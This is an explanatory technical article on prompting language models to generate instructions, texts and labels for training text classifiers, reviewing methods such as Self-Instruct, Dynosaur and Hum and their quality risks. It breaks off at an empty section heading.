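# Using language models to write instruction-tuning data for text classification, and the quality risks

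## What the dataset contains and where the method came from

Text classification means giving a text one or more labels from a predefined list, such as the topic of a news story, the mood of a product review or the intent behind a message to a bank. Developers traditionally build a classifier by collecting thousands of texts, paying people to label them and training a model on the labelled texts, so every new task needs its own labelled set. Since about 2021, researchers have worked on a more flexible design, a model that takes a description of the task along with the text and answers accordingly. Such a model has to train on many different tasks, each described in words, and since late 2022 developers have often used language models to write those tasks.

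### A classifier that reads its task

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) illustrates the difference with content moderation. A conventional safety classifier is trained on content that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a policy, and it infers the boundary from what the unsafe items have in common. It "never actually sees the safety policy", so the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the content as two inputs, so a developer can edit a rule and run the model again. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate, and the gpt-oss-safeguard models are slow and expensive to run across a whole platform.

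One of OpenAI's examples is a gaming forum that wants a rule about cheating. A training record for such a forum could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the forum post asks for, or offers, a way to cheat in an online game. Complaints about other players who cheat are allowed. Answer with one of: violation, allowed. |
| Text | Third ranked match tonight lost to the same guy with an aimbot. Does anyone at the studio even read the reports? |
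| Label | allowed |

The record is an *instance*: one instruction, one input text and the correct label. The two answers at the end of the instruction are the *label space*, the set of answers the model may give. If the forum instead banned any mention of cheating software, the correct label for the same text would be "violation". A model that has only learned to associate aimbots with violations would label the text correctly under this new rule but incorrectly under the original one.

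The training goal fits on one line:

M(instruction, text) = label

The notation comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for instruction data of every kind. Each task *t* has one instruction *I*ₜ and at least one pair of input *X*ₜ,ᵢ and output *Y*ₜ,ᵢ. The model *M* should return *Y*ₜ,ᵢ when given *I*ₜ and *X*ₜ,ᵢ. A dataset can grow by adding tasks (*t*) or by adding texts to existing tasks (*i*), and you can't tell which from the number of instances alone.

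The line between classification and other text tasks is partly a convention. Wang and colleagues counted a task as classification if its outputs came from a small, limited set. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynosaur*, required fewer than ten distinct outputs. That cutoff would exclude some standard classification tests. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 22 English classification datasets, includes one that has 77 intents for banking queries.

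Aarab's benchmark measures *zero-shot* classification, in which the model has seen no labelled examples from the test tasks. Instruction-reading classifiers are built for this use, which is still hard for models of modest size. Aarab scored models by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1. The best system scored 0.72 and was a reranker, a model built to score how well a document matches a search query. Instruction-following language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached at most 0.67.

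Results differ greatly between tasks, which average scores don't show. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) compared approaches on 32 datasets in eight languages. GPT-4 without any examples beat a simple classifier trained on the full human-labelled data on sentiment, but did worse than it on topics and intents, especially when there were many labels. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of the gap is out of date, but *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar split. Models fine-tuned on generated sentiment data did not outperform the large model that wrote the data, while generated data brought large gains on topic and intent tasks.

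Vajjala and Shimangaud argue for training a classifier on generated data instead of prompting the large model for every text. A developer pays to generate the dataset only once, but would have to keep paying to prompt a proprietary model for as long as the classifier runs.

### From hand-written templates to generated tasks

The method starts from *instruction tuning*, which Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) defined in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* as fine-tuning a language model on a collection of datasets described through instructions. They converted 62 public datasets into instruction form because they judged that writing many tasks from scratch would take too many resources. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand, which were sentences with a gap for the input text. Most templates described the dataset's original task, but up to three reversed it, so that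 a sentiment dataset also yielded requests to write a movie review. During training, each example appeared in a randomly chosen template.

For classification tasks, each prompt ended with a list of the allowed answers. Without this list, a model may split its probability among the many ways of saying "yes", so a less suitable answer with only one phrasing can receive a higher probability than any of them.

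Wei and colleagues also counted a task as new only if the model had not been trained on any task of the same type. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type and withheld whole clusters from training. To test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they used a model trained on no inference datasets. Their model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 in zero-shot use on 20 of 25 datasets. When they removed the instructions from training or replaced them with only the dataset's name, performance on withheld tasks fell substantially.

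Wei and colleagues also gave later researchers a reason to want more tasks. When they added training clusters one at a time, average performance on the withheld clusters kept rising through the seventh and last, although the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. If variety helps, the supply of tasks limits the model, and that supply was narrow. A template can only describe a dataset that somebody has already labelled. Wang and colleagues observed in *Self-Instruct* that people who write tasks from scratch mostly come up with popular ones. Crowd workers also tend to settle into predictable habits, and they are expensive, at an estimated $0.50 to $1.00 per example.

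In December 2022, two groups used a language model, the *generator*, to write instruction-tuning data. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues started from 175 human-written tasks, or *seeds*, and had GPT-3 produce 52,445 instructions, 11,584 of them for classification. For *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) used only 15 seeds, taken from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of human-written task definitions.

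Honovich and colleagues prompted the generator with three numbered examples and the heading for a fourth, which it completed. Each example had an instruction, an input and a "constraints" field, which for a classification task stated the allowed answers. The whole dataset was generated from five different sets of three seed examples. They used random sampling at this stage to get varied tasks, then generated the outputs in a separate pass without randomness to make them accurate. In a smaller trial, hiding the constraints field from the generator during the output pass lowered the trained model's score by 3 points on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, and dropping the field altogether lowered it by another 2.2.

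This produced 68,478 examples, and they used 64,000 of them for training. They then asked the generator to rephrase each instruction, usually in a shorter and less formal style, and attached the existing inputs and outputs to the new wordings. That brought the total to 240,670 examples.

Honovich and colleagues trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on 64,000 generated examples and, separately, on 64,000 human-made examples from Super-Natural Instructions. Training on the human-made data gave a higher score on the Super-Natural Instructions test set, 54.0 to 51.9, but a lower one on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, 34.6 to 42.0. Adding the rephrased instructions to the generated data raised its LMentry score to 50.7 and lowered its Super-Natural Instructions score to 49.3. The researchers attribute this to the core examples having the same format as the seeds, which improves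 results on a test in that format and worsens them on others.

At their estimate of two cents per example, 64,000 examples cost about $1,300, compared with $32,000 at the lowest rate for human-written examples. But when they checked 200 core examples by hand, only 113 were correct.

### Rewordings, new tasks and invented examples

People use "synthetic instruction data" for three quite different products, and the quality risks depend on which one a developer has.

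Rewording an instruction adds a new phrasing to the training data without adding a new decision for the model to learn. FLAN's ten templates reword tasks by hand, except for those that reverse the task, and *Unnatural Instructions* uses a language model to rephrase instructions. Because Honovich and colleagues reused the original outputs, a wrong label in the core set is repeated with every new phrasing.

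A generator can instead write new tasks for labels that already exist. In *Dynosaur*, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the name of a public dataset, its column names, a few rows and sometimes its description. GPT-3.5 then proposed tasks and chose the input and output columns for each. For a collection of e-books, it suggested predicting the year of publication from the title and author. Each task applies to every row, so a dataset with *M* rows and *N* proposed tasks yields *N* × *M* instances. This makes the method cheap. *Dynosaur* obtained 5,740 valid tasks and about 800,000 instances from 2,911 datasets for $11.50. The answers come from the dataset, so the generator cannot mislabel a text. But if it misreads what a column means, every row of that task carries the error. The rows it is given are also too few to show every possible label, so *Dynosaur* automatically adds the full list to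 each classification instruction.

In wholly generated data, the model writes the task, the text and the answer. The core of *Unnatural Instructions* was made this way. So was the data in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT models brainstorm lists of tasks and then write examples for each one. The result was 500,000 examples with 150,000 distinct instructions in 93 languages. Data made this way isn't limited to what existing datasets cover, but none of its answers are based on human labels.

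Real projects mix the three. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules for chatbots by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined the rules into policies and had a model paraphrase them, which gave 40,000 distinct policies. These are separate documents, but they draw on only 5,000 different rules. Language models also wrote and labelled the conversations. In training, they added an equal share of examples from four existing safety datasets, with the old labels recast as policy violations.

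### Where the data goes

General instruction followers were the first use, and classification is only part of what they learn: about 22% of the instructions in *Self-Instruct*.

A text-embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can classify a text by finding the label whose numbers are closest to the text's. Wang and colleagues put a one-sentence task description in front of the text, so the same passage can be embedded differently for different tasks. On the twelve classification datasets of MTEB, the standard benchmark for embeddings, their model averaged 78.2 after training on generated data alone and 78.5 with human-labelled data added. Aarab points out that MTEB trains a small classifier on labelled examples before it scores the embeddings, so these averages are weak evidence of zero-shot performance.

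A later replication, *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), also found uneven benefits. Generated pairs of a long text and a short one, the usual format of a classification task, raised classification scores by 6.65 points on average. But most MTEB tasks showed no statistically significant gain from generated data, and some types of data lowered scores on other tasks.

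*Guard models*, which decide whether a conversation breaks a stated policy, have the most obvious need for generated instructions, because each business has its own rules. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, a failure that no standard list of harms covers. Llama Guard 3, a safety model that accepts custom categories, scored only 13.1% F1 on their test of such policies. They designed the test to be hard and to suit their own model's purpose, but a score that low still suggests that a model can accept a custom rule without being able to apply it well. *BARRED* (2026) goes further and trains a guard model from only a policy and a few unlabelled examples.

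### What can go wrong

The most basic risk is a wrong label. In a sample of 200 instances from *Self-Instruct*, only 58% had an acceptable output. Repetition is harder to see, because a generator can reword the same few tasks while the number of instances keeps growing. With label leakage, the instruction or the text contains a cue that reveals the answer, and the model learns the cue. A model may also ignore the instruction and guess the task from the text, which goes unnoticed until someone changes the rule in the instruction. Finally, the test may be contaminated. Aarab avoided models whose developers listed the benchmark's datasets as training targets, but could not rule out that the same public texts were in the pretraining data.

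## Prompting a model to write classification instructions

The instruction comes first because a label can't be judged until the instruction defines what it means. Developers get instructions from a language model in three main ways. They show it a few tasks and have it continue the list, ask it to brainstorm tasks without examples, or give it a labelled dataset and ask which tasks the data could support. Most of the published methods date from 2022 to 2024 and used generators that are now far out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. Projects from 2025 still use the prompts with small changes.

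### Growing a list from seeds

For *Self-Instruct*, the researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets or the test set, which lowers the risk of steering the generator towards the test tasks. Each seed task has one instruction and one worked example, and only 25 are classification tasks.

The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks", followed by eight numbered instructions and then the number nine with nothing after it. GPT-3 at that time was a plain text-completion model, so it would naturally continue the list with a ninth task, then a tenth. The researchers let it run until it stopped, reached the length limit or started on a sixteenth task, so one call could produce up to seven new instructions.

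For each call, Wang and colleagues drew six of the eight examples from the human-written seeds and, for variety, two from the instructions GPT-3 had already generated. This split also limits how far the list can drift, since at most two of the eight examples can be faulty generated tasks. New instructions joined the pool after automatic checks removed any that were too long or too short, closely resembled an existing instruction, or contained words such as "image" or "graph", which usually indicate tasks a text model can't do.

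The researchers next picked out the classification tasks, because they generated the labels before the texts for these tasks and the inputs before the outputs for most others. They showed GPT-3 a list of 31 seed instructions, 12 for classification and 19 for other tasks, each marked "yes" or "no", and had it complete the answer for a new instruction. Detecting whether a Reddit thread contains hate speech is marked "yes". Finding the toxic word in a sentence is marked "no", because the answer could be any word. Detecting a stereotype is also marked "no" if the model has to explain what it finds. Choosing the oldest person from a list is marked "yes", although the possible answers change with every input. A developer who wants a fixed set of labels for each task would have to remove such tasks.

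The whole dataset cost about $600 to generate. Classification tasks made up 22% of the instructions, compared with 14% of the seeds. A manual check found that 92% of GPT-3's instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of its outputs were acceptable.

However, a valid task is not always a usable classification instruction. The generated instructions average 16 words, and some leave out the allowed answers. One of the human-written tasks is to decide whether the user in a dialogue is satisfied with a service, answering "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". A generated instruction for the same task, "Classify whether the user is satisfied with the service", omits these answers. Neither version covers a customer who thanks the agent but is still waiting for a refund.

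Adding more instructions of this kind also brought diminishing benefits. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes and had people rate its responses to everyday requests. The ratings almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. On Super-NaturalInstructions, where many test tasks are classification, scores levelled off after only a few hundred. The researchers suggest the generated tasks were too different from standard research tasks to improve scores further.

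In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) repeated the seed method with three small open models (two sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B). They kept the 175 seeds and the mix of six human-written and two generated examples, and had each model write 15,000 instructions, which took about 20 days on a single graphics processor. They also added reinforcement learning, but only to improve the inputs and outputs. The new method beat the original on about two thirds of 119 test tasks, but by tiny margins. With the smaller Llama model, the average score rose from 6.04 to 6.16 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues had reported 6.8 for untuned GPT-3 and 39.9 for their tuned version. Scores this low are weak evidence about whether the instructions were good training material.

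Roy and colleagues also compared each new instruction with its closest match in the *Self-Instruct* data and found an average similarity of about 0.62, where 1 means identical wording. They take this as a sign that small models can write good instructions. It also means that a new generator with the old seeds reproduces many of the old tasks.

Seeding works best for a developer who already has good examples of the tasks they want. Wang and colleagues note that seeds with coding tasks make the generator more likely to write coding tasks, and the same should hold for moderation rules or support tickets. DynaGuard expanded a set of hand-written chatbot rules in a similar way. A seed with a full label list and clear definitions also gives the generator a better pattern to copy than a single short question.

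### Brainstorming the tasks before writing examples

In their work on text embeddings, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft used no seed tasks for classification. Their first prompt begins "Brainstorm a list of potentially useful text classification tasks" and ends with "Be creative!" Its only guideline is that the tasks should cover a diverse range of domains and task types. The reply had to be a Python list of about 20 tasks, one sentence each, with no explanation.

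They then opened a new session for each example, so the generator saw one task and not the rest of the list. This second prompt was for a text, its correct label and a misleading label that would be valid for the task but less suitable. Several slots in it changed at random:

| Slot | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Length of the text in words | under 10, or a minimum of 10, 50, 100 or 200 |
| Education needed to understand it | high school, college, PhD |
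| Clarity | clear, understandable with some effort, ambiguous |
| Language | drawn from a long list, with common languages more likely |

Excluding languages, this gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions of the prompt for each task. The slots vary the texts written for a task, while variety in the tasks themselves comes from the brainstormed list.

The Microsoft team had first tried to generate the task and the example with a single prompt. They dropped this approach because the data was less diverse, but they published no figures on the difference. One likely reason for the lower diversity is that the model starts from nothing in every call and often returns to the most obvious task, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. When it writes 20 tasks in a row, the earlier ones are in its context, so it is less likely to repeat them.

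That benefit applies only within a single list. At 20 tasks per reply, the team's 150,000 unique instructions would take about 7,500 lists. The brainstorming prompt for classification has no random slots, so replies could differ only through random sampling. The researchers increased this randomness by raising the sampling settings above their defaults. They removed only exact duplicates, so some of the "unique" instructions may describe the same task in different words.

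Each instruction had only about three examples on average, but the instructions still helped. In a test with slightly different training data, the model averaged 78.3 on MTEB's classification datasets with instructions describing the specific task and 72.3 without instructions. Replacing each instruction with a short prefix ("classify:" for classification tasks) gave 71.1.

This format suits embedding models better than models that write out their answers. An embedding model compares the text with each label separately, so the instruction doesn't have to list the labels, as it would for a model that writes its answer. The two-step prompts don't provide a list, because the generator makes up a correct and a misleading label for each example and may use different labels for the next example of the same task. To use the method for a model that writes its answers, a developer would have to set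 each task's labels during the brainstorming step.

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *NV-EMBED*, kept the classification prompt almost word for word. They requested about 40 tasks per list instead of 20, restricted the data to English and used Mixtral 8x22B, an open model. This produced 60,000 tasks with an average of two examples each, and a third of the examples were for classification. Adding this data raised their model's MTEB average from 72.07 to 72.31 and its classification average from 90.34 to 90.37. But they had already trained the model on the training sections of all twelve MTEB classification datasets, so the generated tasks could add little. The result doesn't show how useful the tasks would be to a model that wasn't trained on those datasets.

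The method also works with a much smaller generator. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* replicates both steps with two sizes of Llama 3.1. One embedding model scored 65.4 on MTEB with public data alone, 66.6 with added data from the 8-billion-parameter generator and 66.9 with added data from the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller generator cost a fifth as much as the larger one and less than a fiftieth as much as GPT-4o.

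*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a more structured brainstorming call, in which each idea has a name, a one-paragraph description, a category and a probability between 0 and 1. With OpenAI's models, the software enforces this structure. The format is for ideas of any kind, but it would solve two problems with describing classification tasks in one sentence. A paragraph has room for labels and their definitions, and the categories let a developer count the tasks in each area before paying to generate examples.

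### Writing instructions for data that already has labels

If suitable labelled data exists, a developer can keep the human labels and generate only the instructions. Yin and colleagues did this for *Dynosaur* with English datasets from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and data. They excluded datasets that had no licence or whose licence forbade adaptation, and they removed index columns, which only number the rows.

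The prompt starts with the goal of designing up to three tasks for the dataset. Each task needs an instruction, one or more input columns and exactly one output column. The prompt then gives two worked examples, which the researchers chose from four they had written by hand. One uses SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and its three tasks are to answer the question, write a question about the article and write a title for the passage. The details of the new dataset come next, including the summary from its page, followed by a note that lists the valid column names and forbids using the same column for input and output.

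A dataset of Android app reviews has columns for the app's package name, the review, the date and the star rating. Predicting the rating from the review would be a natural classification task. GPT-3.5 also proposed writing a review from the package name alone. The researchers list this as an error because a name like "com.mantz_it.rfanalyzer" gives too little information.

Yin and colleagues ran the prompt both with and without the dataset's summary. With the summary, GPT-3.5 could work out what the dataset was for, but it tended to propose similar tasks. Without it, the column names suggested less obvious ones, such as guessing the title of a Wikipedia article from its text. The researchers then trained two models on different versions of the data and tested them on Super-NaturalInstructions:

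| Training data | T5-3B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full *Dynosaur* sample | 40.4 | 41.2 |
| Only instructions generated with the summary | 40.0 | 37.6 |
| Only instructions generated without the summary | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Label lists removed from the instructions | 37.8 | 37.0 |

Both models had their highest ROUGE-L scores with the two kinds of instruction together. T5's score fell more without the summary-based instructions, while LLaMA's fell more without the others. These results give no good reason to prefer one prompt, and running both takes little compute.

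GPT-3.5 often broke the rules in the prompt. The researchers discarded tasks that named a column that didn't exist, had more than one output column, or used the same column as both input and output. They also removed duplicates between the two runs. Of the 13,610 generated tasks, 5,740 (42%) were valid and distinct. Ordinary code can make all of these checks, but it can't detect an instruction that names real columns and misdescribes their contents.

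*Dynosaur* ends classification instructions with a sentence that lists the labels, beginning "Answers must be one of". As the table shows, removing this sentence hurt both models more than leaving out either kind of instruction. However, the list is only as clear as the dataset's own labels. If a column stores the answers as 0 and 1, the instruction also has to explain what the numbers mean.

Yin and colleagues also discarded classification tasks with extremely uneven answers, including those where every row had the same answer. A model can score well on such a task by always giving the most common answer, without learning anything about the instruction or the text.

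Crowd workers checked 200 *Dynosaur* instances and judged 84% completely correct. Another 7% had a wrong output, 5% a wrong input and 4% a wrong instruction. One of the faulty instructions referred to "the input from COSMOS QA", a dataset name that would mean nothing to a user. The equivalent figure for completely correct instances in *Self-Instruct* was 54%, but one of its authors did that check, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

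The training results were good for the price. A *Dynosaur* sample of about 67,000 instances cost $1.36 to generate, compared with about $500 for the 52,000 instances of Alpaca, another dataset written by an OpenAI model. T5-3B scored 40.4 after training on the *Dynosaur* sample, 37.1 with *Self-Instruct* data and 36.6 with Alpaca. Training on the human-written instructions of Super-NaturalInstructions gave a higher score, 43.4, and adding the *Dynosaur* sample raised it to 44.1.

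Part of *Dynosaur*'s lead over the other generated datasets may come from how the researchers chose the sample. Most *Dynosaur* tasks involve writing text, but a large share of the test tasks are classification, so the researchers picked classification tasks more often. They made up 300 of the 681 tasks in the sample. The *Self-Instruct* and Alpaca data didn't have this advantage, though a developer who wants a classifier should also favor classification tasks.

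The collection can also grow as people publish new datasets. Hugging Face received about 144 a day in 2023. However, a model may forget old tasks as it learns new ones. Yin and colleagues split the training into three stages and, from the second stage on, repeated 50 tasks from the stage before. Repeating the tasks whose instructions least resembled the new ones worked best. With this method, T5-3B scored 39.9, compared with 38.2 without repetition and 40.4 when it trained on everything at once.

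### Changing the rule as well as the wording

*Dynosaur* gets several tasks from one dataset by choosing different columns, while a later project called Hum does so by rewriting the labelling rule. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built Hum to improve language understanding in general, including reading comprehension and text classification (*Improving Natural Language Understanding for LLMs via Large-Scale Instruction Synthesis*). But about three quarters of its 2.8 million instructions are for information extraction, which means finding names, relations and events in a text.

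They were responding to earlier models that had trained mainly on extraction tasks, with instructions in one rigid format. One of these models, Llama3-iepile, scored 86.6 F1 on the sentiment of film reviews with an instruction in the usual format. It scored 0 with a richer type of instruction, which could include guidelines, extra rules or a different answer format. Random guessing between two labels would score around 50, so the model was probably answering in the wrong format. The Llama 3 model it was based on scored about 90 with either type of instruction.

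Yuan and colleagues varied their instructions in three ways. They added guidelines, such as a description of each label or examples of what does and doesn't belong to it. They swapped label names for synonyms, so that "Position" might become "Job" or "Occupation". They also sometimes hid a name completely. In one example, the relation "kill" becomes "Label1", with the definition "To cause the death of someone", so a model has to use the definition because it can't guess the meaning from the name.

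Their second method changes the correct answer. They gave GPT-4 a text with its existing label and had it write the rule the label followed. GPT-4 then altered the rule slightly and supplied a new answer. For a text about a company director, the original rule was to extract every academic degree, which gave three entries. The new rule was to extract only the highest degree, so the answer became "Ph.D." The same text has two instructions with different correct answers, so a model can't get both right from the text alone. The classification equivalent would be the gaming forum's two versions of its cheating rule.

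The third method varies the format of the answer. For a political news story, the answer might be "Political" in one instance and a small JSON object containing the same word in another.

Yuan and colleagues tested each method by converting its instructions back to the basic format and retraining. Without the altered rules, which appear in only about 1% of the dataset, scores fell on all four tests, by only 0.2 points for recognising names but by 11 points for finding the details of events in legal texts. None of the four was a text classification test, and only 1% of Hum's instructions are for text classification. The one classification dataset in the main results was the film reviews, where Qwen2 scored between 89 and 90 both before and after training on Hum. The altered rules are a promising way to make a classifier follow its instruction, but Hum provides almost no direct evidence that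 they work for classification. They also lose the main advantage of existing data, its human labels, because GPT-4 wrote the new answers.

### A sample prompt, line by line

The invented prompt below combines the useful parts of these methods. It is for a housing association that wants to sort messages from its tenants. It would produce only the instructions, and a separate call would produce the texts and labels.

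| Part | Line of the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Write ten classification tasks for messages that tenants send to a housing association. Each task must require a different decision about the message. | Keeps the tasks close to their real use. The developer can change the domain or the type of message in each call to get more variety. |
| Label space | Give each task two to six labels and list all of them in the instruction. | Fixes the answers before any texts exist, so every example of a task has the same set. |
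| Borderline cases | Define each label in one sentence. Describe two kinds of message that could fit more than one label, and state which label is correct. | Settles the cases on which careful readers would otherwise disagree. |
| "Other" class | If a real message might fit none of the labels, add the label "other" and define what belongs there. | Provides a correct answer for messages that have nothing to do with the task. |
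| Answer format | End each instruction with a sentence that fixes the form of the answer, such as one label and nothing else. | Makes the answers easy for software to read. |
| Reply format | Return a JSON list with the fields name, instruction, labels and borderline cases. Do not write any messages yet. | Lets software reject incomplete tasks and keeps the two steps separate. |

The *Dynosaur* experiment is good evidence for listing the labels. The evidence for including definitions is less direct. Yuan and colleagues gave their tuned Qwen2 model different amounts of guidance at test time. Descriptions of the relations it had to find raised its score from 26.9 to 41.8, and descriptions with examples raised it to 45.1. On recognising names, descriptions added only about 2 points, while examples added 7. A short example for each borderline case may therefore be worth including.

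The case for an "other" class rests on reasoning more than on experiments. Aarab tested language models by prompting them to choose the single best option from a list, so a message that fits none of the labels still gets one. The "other" class needs its own definition, or the generator may use it for any message that is hard to label.

Aarab's prompt also sets a strict answer format. Each label has a letter, and the model must reply with only that letter. This makes scoring simple, but the failure of Llama3-iepile shows the danger of training on only one format. A developer could use letters for some tasks, label names for others and JSON for the rest.

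From the prompt above, a generator might return this instruction:

> Decide how soon the housing association needs to act on the tenant's message. "Emergency" means people are in danger or the home is being seriously damaged now. "Repair" means something needs fixing but can wait. "Other" means the message does not report a fault. If the tenant has already stopped the danger, choose "repair". If the message reports a fault and also asks about rent, judge only the fault. Answer with one label only.

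Suppose a tenant writes that water came through the ceiling last night until a neighbour turned off the supply. The correct label is "repair", because the danger is over. If the instructions left out the sentence about dangers that the tenant has already stopped, people could reasonably disagree about whether to label the message "emergency" or "repair", and the model that writes the training labels might choose either.

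## Producing texts and labels for each instruction

An instruction becomes training data once it has texts to classify and a correct label for each. A language model can write a text and then label it, or start with a label and write a text to fit it. The order affects how many examples each class gets and how easy they are to classify.

### Text first or label first

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-3 write an input for each instruction and then answer it. For classification tasks, the inputs tended to fall into one class. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, probably because most sentences in its training data were correct.

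For classification, GPT-3 therefore listed the possible labels first and then wrote an input for each one, so the grammar task got an ungrammatical sentence as well as a correct one.

If *x* is the text and *y* is the label, the two orders are:

- text first: p(x) × p(y | x)
- label first: p(y) × p(x | y)

Both products equal p(x, y), the probability of that text and label occurring together, so a perfect generator would produce the same data either way. When a real generator writes the text first, its biases determine the class balance. Starting with the label lets the developer set p(y) directly, but the errors then appear in p(x | y), where some texts don't fit their label and others fit it too obviously.

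Label-first generation may suit stronger generators better. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) compared the two orders for pictures whose labels mark the positions of objects. Starting with the picture usually worked better when the models of the data were weak, but starting with the labels began to work better as the models improved. This is only indirect evidence about text.

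One of the worked tasks in the label-first prompt from *Self-Instruct* has examples that are too easy. The task is to detect hate speech in a Reddit thread. The hateful text is a racist insult, and the harmless one is about cooking a steak on the grill. A model could separate the two by topic without learning what hate speech is. A harmless thread in which somebody reports a racist insult would be harder to classify and more useful. Another task in the same prompt has better examples. It pairs the claim that the US housing market will crash soon with two documents about falling sales, only one of which supports the claim.

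The wording of a generated text can also reveal its label. A generator asked for a tenant's message that counts as an "emergency" may well begin with "This is an emergency!" Some real tenants write that, but many only say that water is coming through the ceiling. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) estimated how much a classifier gained from such words. Adding generated patents raised its F1 score from 0.120 to 0.702. When the researchers masked the label names and retrained the classifier, it scored 0.654, so most of the gain didn't depend on the names. The next section covers ways to find these cues.

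Lehmann and Werthebach (2026) point out in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* that putting a label in the prompt doesn't guarantee a text that matches it. They add that generating the text and label together instead is convenient but gives the developer less control, and that labelling the texts afterwards usually introduces some errors.

Their own solution is to let ordinary code set the labels. They needed German hospital letters in which every name, date and other personal detail was marked. Code chose the details, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a letter with placeholders, and code then filled the placeholders and recorded their positions. Of the 1,150 letters, 40 (3.5%) had broken placeholders. This method can guarantee labels only for the details that the code inserts. When Gemini searched the letters for unmarked personal details, it found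 some in another 75, most often an age that it had made up itself.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to sorting Portuguese legal communications. Software first chooses the facts of a case, such as the deadline and whether there is a sanction. Fixed rules turn those facts into labels, and the text is written last. For the housing association, the facts might be "water came through the ceiling" and "a neighbour has turned off the supply", which the rules would label as "repair". The generator could write the message from the facts alone, without the label, which makes it less likely to use the label's name. But if the message leaves out the neighbour, the label is wrong. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, describes projects that guard against this by fixing the label before generation and having a separate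 model check each record before accepting it.

A developer who already has unlabelled texts can start from those. For *AQuilt*, Ke, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a real text and write a question about it, reasoning and an answer. They trained it on 703,000 examples, most of which came from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. About 66,000 of the examples were for text classification. The model also scores its own output from 1 to 5, and by default the researchers discard anything that scores 2 or less.

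Real texts have the style of the texts that the classifier will be used on, and nobody wrote them to match a label. However, a class that is rare in the collection will also be rare in the training data. Ke and colleagues didn't test their data on ordinary topic or sentiment classification. Their closest test was a set of yes-or-no questions about medical papers. Training on the generated data raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on these questions from 56.6% to 74.0%, but Llama 3's only from 73.6% to 75.2%.

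### The template with a misleading label

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft wrote the most widely copied prompt for this step. It asks for one example of a brainstormed task as a JSON object, a format of named fields that software can read. The settings for length, language, difficulty and clarity change at random. The main parts of the template affect the data as follows:

| Part | What the prompt asks for | What can go wrong |
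|---|---|---|
| Input text | A text that suits the task, in a given length and language | It is the first field, so the generator writes it before the label. |
| Label | The correct label | The generator chooses the wording, which may change from one example to the next. |
| Misleading label | A valid label for the task that fits the text less well | It may fit just as well as the "correct" one. |
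| Difficulty | A text that needs a given level of education | Harder vocabulary doesn't make the decision harder. |
| Clarity | A text that is more or less clear | An ambiguous text may not have a single correct label. |
| Label words | A text that contains neither of the two labels | The generator can still use a synonym that is just as revealing. |

A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the fields in this template makes it produce the text before the label. This carries the same risk of skewed classes as the first version of *Self-Instruct*. A developer can control the balance by putting the required label in the prompt.

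The misleading label is there because of how embedding models learn. During training, the model compares the instruction and text (*q*) with the correct label (*d*⁺) and a set of wrong labels (*n*). The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L = −log [ φ(q, d⁺) / (φ(q, d⁺) + Σ φ(q, nᵢ)) ]

φ(q, d) = exp(cos(q, d) / 0.02)

Here cos measures how similar the two embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. The loss is small when the correct label is much closer to the text than any wrong one. Most of the wrong labels come from other examples in the same training batch, so they are usually unrelated to the text.

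Suppose the tenant's message about the ceiling has a similarity of 0.80 to "repair", 0.76 to "emergency" and 0.40 to "sports news". Dividing the similarities by 0.02 magnifies their differences, so "emergency" gets e⁻², or about 14%, of the weight of "repair", while "sports news" gets e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. If "emergency" is the only wrong label, the loss is about 0.13. If the wrong labels are instead 2,000 labels as remote as "sports news", the loss is about 0.000004. The model can learn almost nothing more from the remote labels, but it still has to learn to separate "repair" from "emergency".

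The same calculation makes a badly chosen misleading label harmful. If "emergency" is also a reasonable answer, training pushes the text away from it just as strongly.

A model that writes its answers doesn't use this loss, but a developer can still put the misleading label in its list of allowed answers, which guarantees at least one plausible wrong option.

The Microsoft team discarded every reply that wasn't valid JSON. GPT-3.5 wrote a quarter of the data, and some of its replies didn't strictly follow the guidelines. The team kept those replies because they helped in early experiments.

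### Writing all the classes together

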